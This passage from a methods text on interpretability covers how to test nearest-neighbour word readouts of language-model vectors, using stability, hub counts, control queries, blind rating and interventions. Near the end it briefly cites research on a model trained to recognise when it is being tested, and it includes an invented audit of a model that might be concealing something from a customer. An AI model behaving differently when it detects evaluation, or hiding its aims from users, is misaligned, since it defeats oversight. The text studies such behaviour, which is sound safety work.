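Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Three word2vec models that differed only in their random starting point shared an average of four out of ten neighbours for "international". Within groups of equally frequent words, stability hardly depended on how many neighbours they compared. *Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that the number does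 matter for individual words, and that a word that seems stable with five neighbours may not be among the stable ones with 50. A group's average can stay the same while the order of the words within it changes, so a stability score for a particular word should be reported with k, the number of neighbours compared.

Retraining a large language model 20 times is impractical, but *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) shows that retraining is sometimes unnecessary. Its method, GloVe-V, calculates an error for each vector from a single GloVe model, so a list of the occupations nearest to "doctor" can include a 95% interval for each cosine. GloVe-V and a bootstrap measure different things. A rare word that many documents use in the same way may look stable when documents are resampled, even though its vector fits the data poorly.

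For a language model, one can still resample the data used to produce the query vector. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted a direction for each of 31 languages that separates a model's default assistant behaviour from role-playing. Two independent extractions had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Looking up the neighbours of both versions would show which words appear in both lists. With 20 versions, one could print beside each word the number of lists that include it.

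### Blind rating and prediction

People are good at finding themes in lists of words, so a rater who knows where a list came from will usually see a connection. In blind rating, the researcher guards against this by mixing real lists with control lists and having the rater score them all without knowing which is which. In a stricter version, the rater sees each list with four possible inputs and picks the one that produced it. The wrong inputs should again be on the same subject as the right one. With 40 lists, guessing would give ten right answers on average, and 16 or more would happen by luck less than 3% of the time.

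Hollowell avoided part of this problem by counting only the tokens that a fixed rule could classify. The study did not judge whether single words such as "pounding" fitted an emotion, since a hammer can pound as well as a heart.

Another way to test a label is to measure how well it predicts a feature's responses. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for features of Llama 3.1 8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. A second model used only the label to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each token in a text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Their baseline gave each new feature the label of the most similar feature that already had one, which is a nearest-neighbour readout with k = 1.

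| Source of the label | Features | Whole activation vectors | Differences between two activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest labelled feature | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Existing labels | 0.43 | – | – |

The nearest neighbour did fairly well on features, where even the existing labels reached only 0.43. It did much worse on differences between activations, a kind of vector researchers often use for steering. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether a word seems to fit, but it covers only what activates a vector, not what effects the vector has afterwards.

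### Interventions

An intervention means changing the vector and observing what the model does. Replacing the vector with an uninformative one shows whether the model needs it. Aswal and colleagues removed all the latent vectors at test time, both on arithmetic problems and on a task of following links in a graph.

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, vectors removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, vectors removed |
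|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered training order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph task, earlier researchers had interpreted Coconut's vectors as a search that weighs several paths at once. Aswal and colleagues reproduced the pattern, but Coconut was almost as accurate without the vectors. On arithmetic, CODI lost 16 percentage points of accuracy and the control lost 5, although the control's vectors had matched the intermediate results more often. The readability of the vectors was therefore a poor guide to how much the model relied on them. In the Coconut version with an altered training order, the vectors mattered but made the answers worse.

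Removal can miss a real influence if the model has another way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore also copied vectors from a run on one problem into a run on another, and measured how far this restored the original output:

effect = 1 − KL(original, patched) / KL(original, corrupted).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The corrupted run is on the other problem, and the patched run is the same run with the copied vectors. An effect of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On the graph task, the latent vectors had an effect near zero, which agrees with the removal test. On arithmetic, in both versions of Coconut and in CODI, copying all the latent vectors together restored more than copying parts of the prompt did.

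*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four models that reason about images with latent vectors. For each model, at least one kind of uninformative replacement for these vectors left accuracy roughly unchanged. Trying several replacements is sensible, because an unusual vector can disrupt a model even if the original contained no useful information.

None of these tests checks the words on the list. A vector may be essential to an answer for reasons unrelated to its nearest tokens. To test the label "delivery", one can swap its direction for another word's and use random directions as a control, as Gong and colleagues did for longer concepts. One should predict how the answer will change before making the swap. Even a good result covers only the named part of the vector. A failure is hard to interpret if later layers transform the vector before it affects the output,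 as happens with function vectors.

### Numbers that belong with the list

Several of these controls produce a number that fits beside the list.

| Number or detail | Problem it reveals |
|---|---|
| Score of each neighbour | weak matches |
| Scores at later ranks, such as 10 and 100 | a top five that hardly differs from what follows |
| Best scores of control queries | matches no better than chance |
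| k-occurrence of each neighbour, with k and the number of lists | hubs |
| Source and size of the pool, and any exclusions | words that could not have appeared |
| Similarity score, centring and normalisation | lists that change with the method |

Counting k-occurrences for 1,000 reference vectors in the largest GPT-2 takes about 80 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second.

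Ranks alone don't show whether a match is weak, because some candidate always comes first. They are more useful for a word chosen in advance. Hollowell measured where each emotion's own word ranked among Gemma's 256,000 tokens. The median rank was about 20,200 at layer 21 and 3,900 at layer 24. Hollowell calls the earlier layers unreadable, which is fair if you look only at the top five words. But a random ordering would give a median of 128,000, so the vectors may have pointed weakly towards the right words well before those words reached the top five. Common words could also rank that high for any vector. Checking where "guilty" ranks for the "calm" vector would help distinguish these explanations.

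Raw cosines can't be compared across layers or models because anisotropy, which raises the cosine between unrelated vectors, varies so much between them. The rise from 0.960 to 0.987 for "afraid" and "scared" doesn't by itself show that the model brought them closer together, since all the emotion vectors might have become more similar. A comparison needs a common scale. If s is the best score on a list and N control queries went through the same search, one can report

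p = (1 + number of control queries with a best score of at least s) / (1 + N).

This has the same meaning at every layer and in every model, provided the control queries match the layer. With 200 lists, about ten will have p below 0.05 by chance, so the report should also give the number of lists examined.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an auditor examines a language model as it answers a customer's email about a late delivery. At a middle layer, the five tokens closest to the model's vector are "secret", "hidden", "private", "covert" and "concealed", which makes it look as if the model is concealing something from the customer.

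The pool is all 50,000 tokens in the model's input table, and the score is cosine without centring. The auditor now collects 1,000 reference vectors from ordinary emails at the same layer and adds the sixth neighbour to the list. Each token's cosine with the reference vectors has a standard deviation of 0.03.

| Rank | Token | Cosine | Average cosine with reference vectors | Standard deviations above average | k-occurrence (k = 5) |
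|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | secret | 0.412 | 0.415 | −0.1 | 561 |
| 2 | hidden | 0.409 | 0.410 | 0.0 | 503 |
| 3 | private | 0.405 | 0.408 | −0.1 | 468 |
| 4 | covert | 0.398 | 0.310 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 5 | concealed | 0.396 | 0.402 | −0.2 | 410 |
| 6 | delivery | 0.395 | 0.250 | 4.8 | 6 |

The average k-occurrence in this pool is 5 × 1,000 / 50,000, or 0.1, but four of the five tokens each appear on more than 400 lists. Their scores here are no higher than usual. The top score is also unremarkable, since 930 of the 1,000 reference lists have a best score at least as high.

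Chance could explain "covert", even though it isn't a hub and scores well above its own average. If the scores are normally distributed, about 85 of the 50,000 tokens would score this far above their own averages by chance. The auditor noticed this one because it fitted the theme that the hubs had suggested.

The most informative token is "delivery", which missed the top five by 0.001. Only 21 of 1,000 random vectors with the same mean and spread have any token that stands out as far from its average as "delivery" does, so p is 22/1,001, or about 0.02. The list now supports a much more modest interpretation, that the vector is related to the subject of the email. It doesn't prove that the model is being open with the customer, because a vocabulary readout could easily miss a plan to conceal something. The auditor would need an intervention to find out whether even "delivery" affects the answer.

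### What recent papers report

Recent papers often list the words without most of these numbers. Hollowell gives the five highest and five lowest tokens for twelve emotions but not their scores. Hollowell is unusually careful about normalisation, however. The Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Hollowell replicates did not report whether the vectors were normalised, so Hollowell tried both. With Gemma's final normalisation, "guilt" dropped out of the top five for the guilt vector, and the lists for fear and surprise began with unrelated fragments. That normalisation uses learned factors, some as large as 82, which can magnify parts of a vector unrelated to the emotion. A reader who knew only that the tokens came from "the unembedding matrix" could not reproduce the table.

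Yoo and colleagues applied the J-lens to their assistant directions and also give words without scores. But they report how many of the 31 languages share a word, which works much like a k-occurrence. At the assistant end, "activities" was in the top ten for 23 languages and "assistance" for 21. At the other end, a Chinese word for "eternal" was in the top ten for 27 languages and the German "Erotische" for 28. One of those two words ranked first there in every language except Chinese.

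This could be real agreement, because the directions are similar, with an average cosine of 0.785 among the languages other than Chinese, or the words could be hubs that score highly for many unrelated directions. Counting how often the words appear for random directions would help to decide. Yoo and colleagues already used a random direction as a control when they steered the model. They also report that the ordinary logit lens gave nothing interpretable for any of the languages.

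Papers report numerical tests more often when there is a right answer to compare with. Aswal and colleagues give confidence intervals, and Li and colleagues give standard errors. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark its answer when it recognised a test. They found that J-lens scores for words about testing did not consistently predict the mark better than chance, even after subtracting scores for control words.
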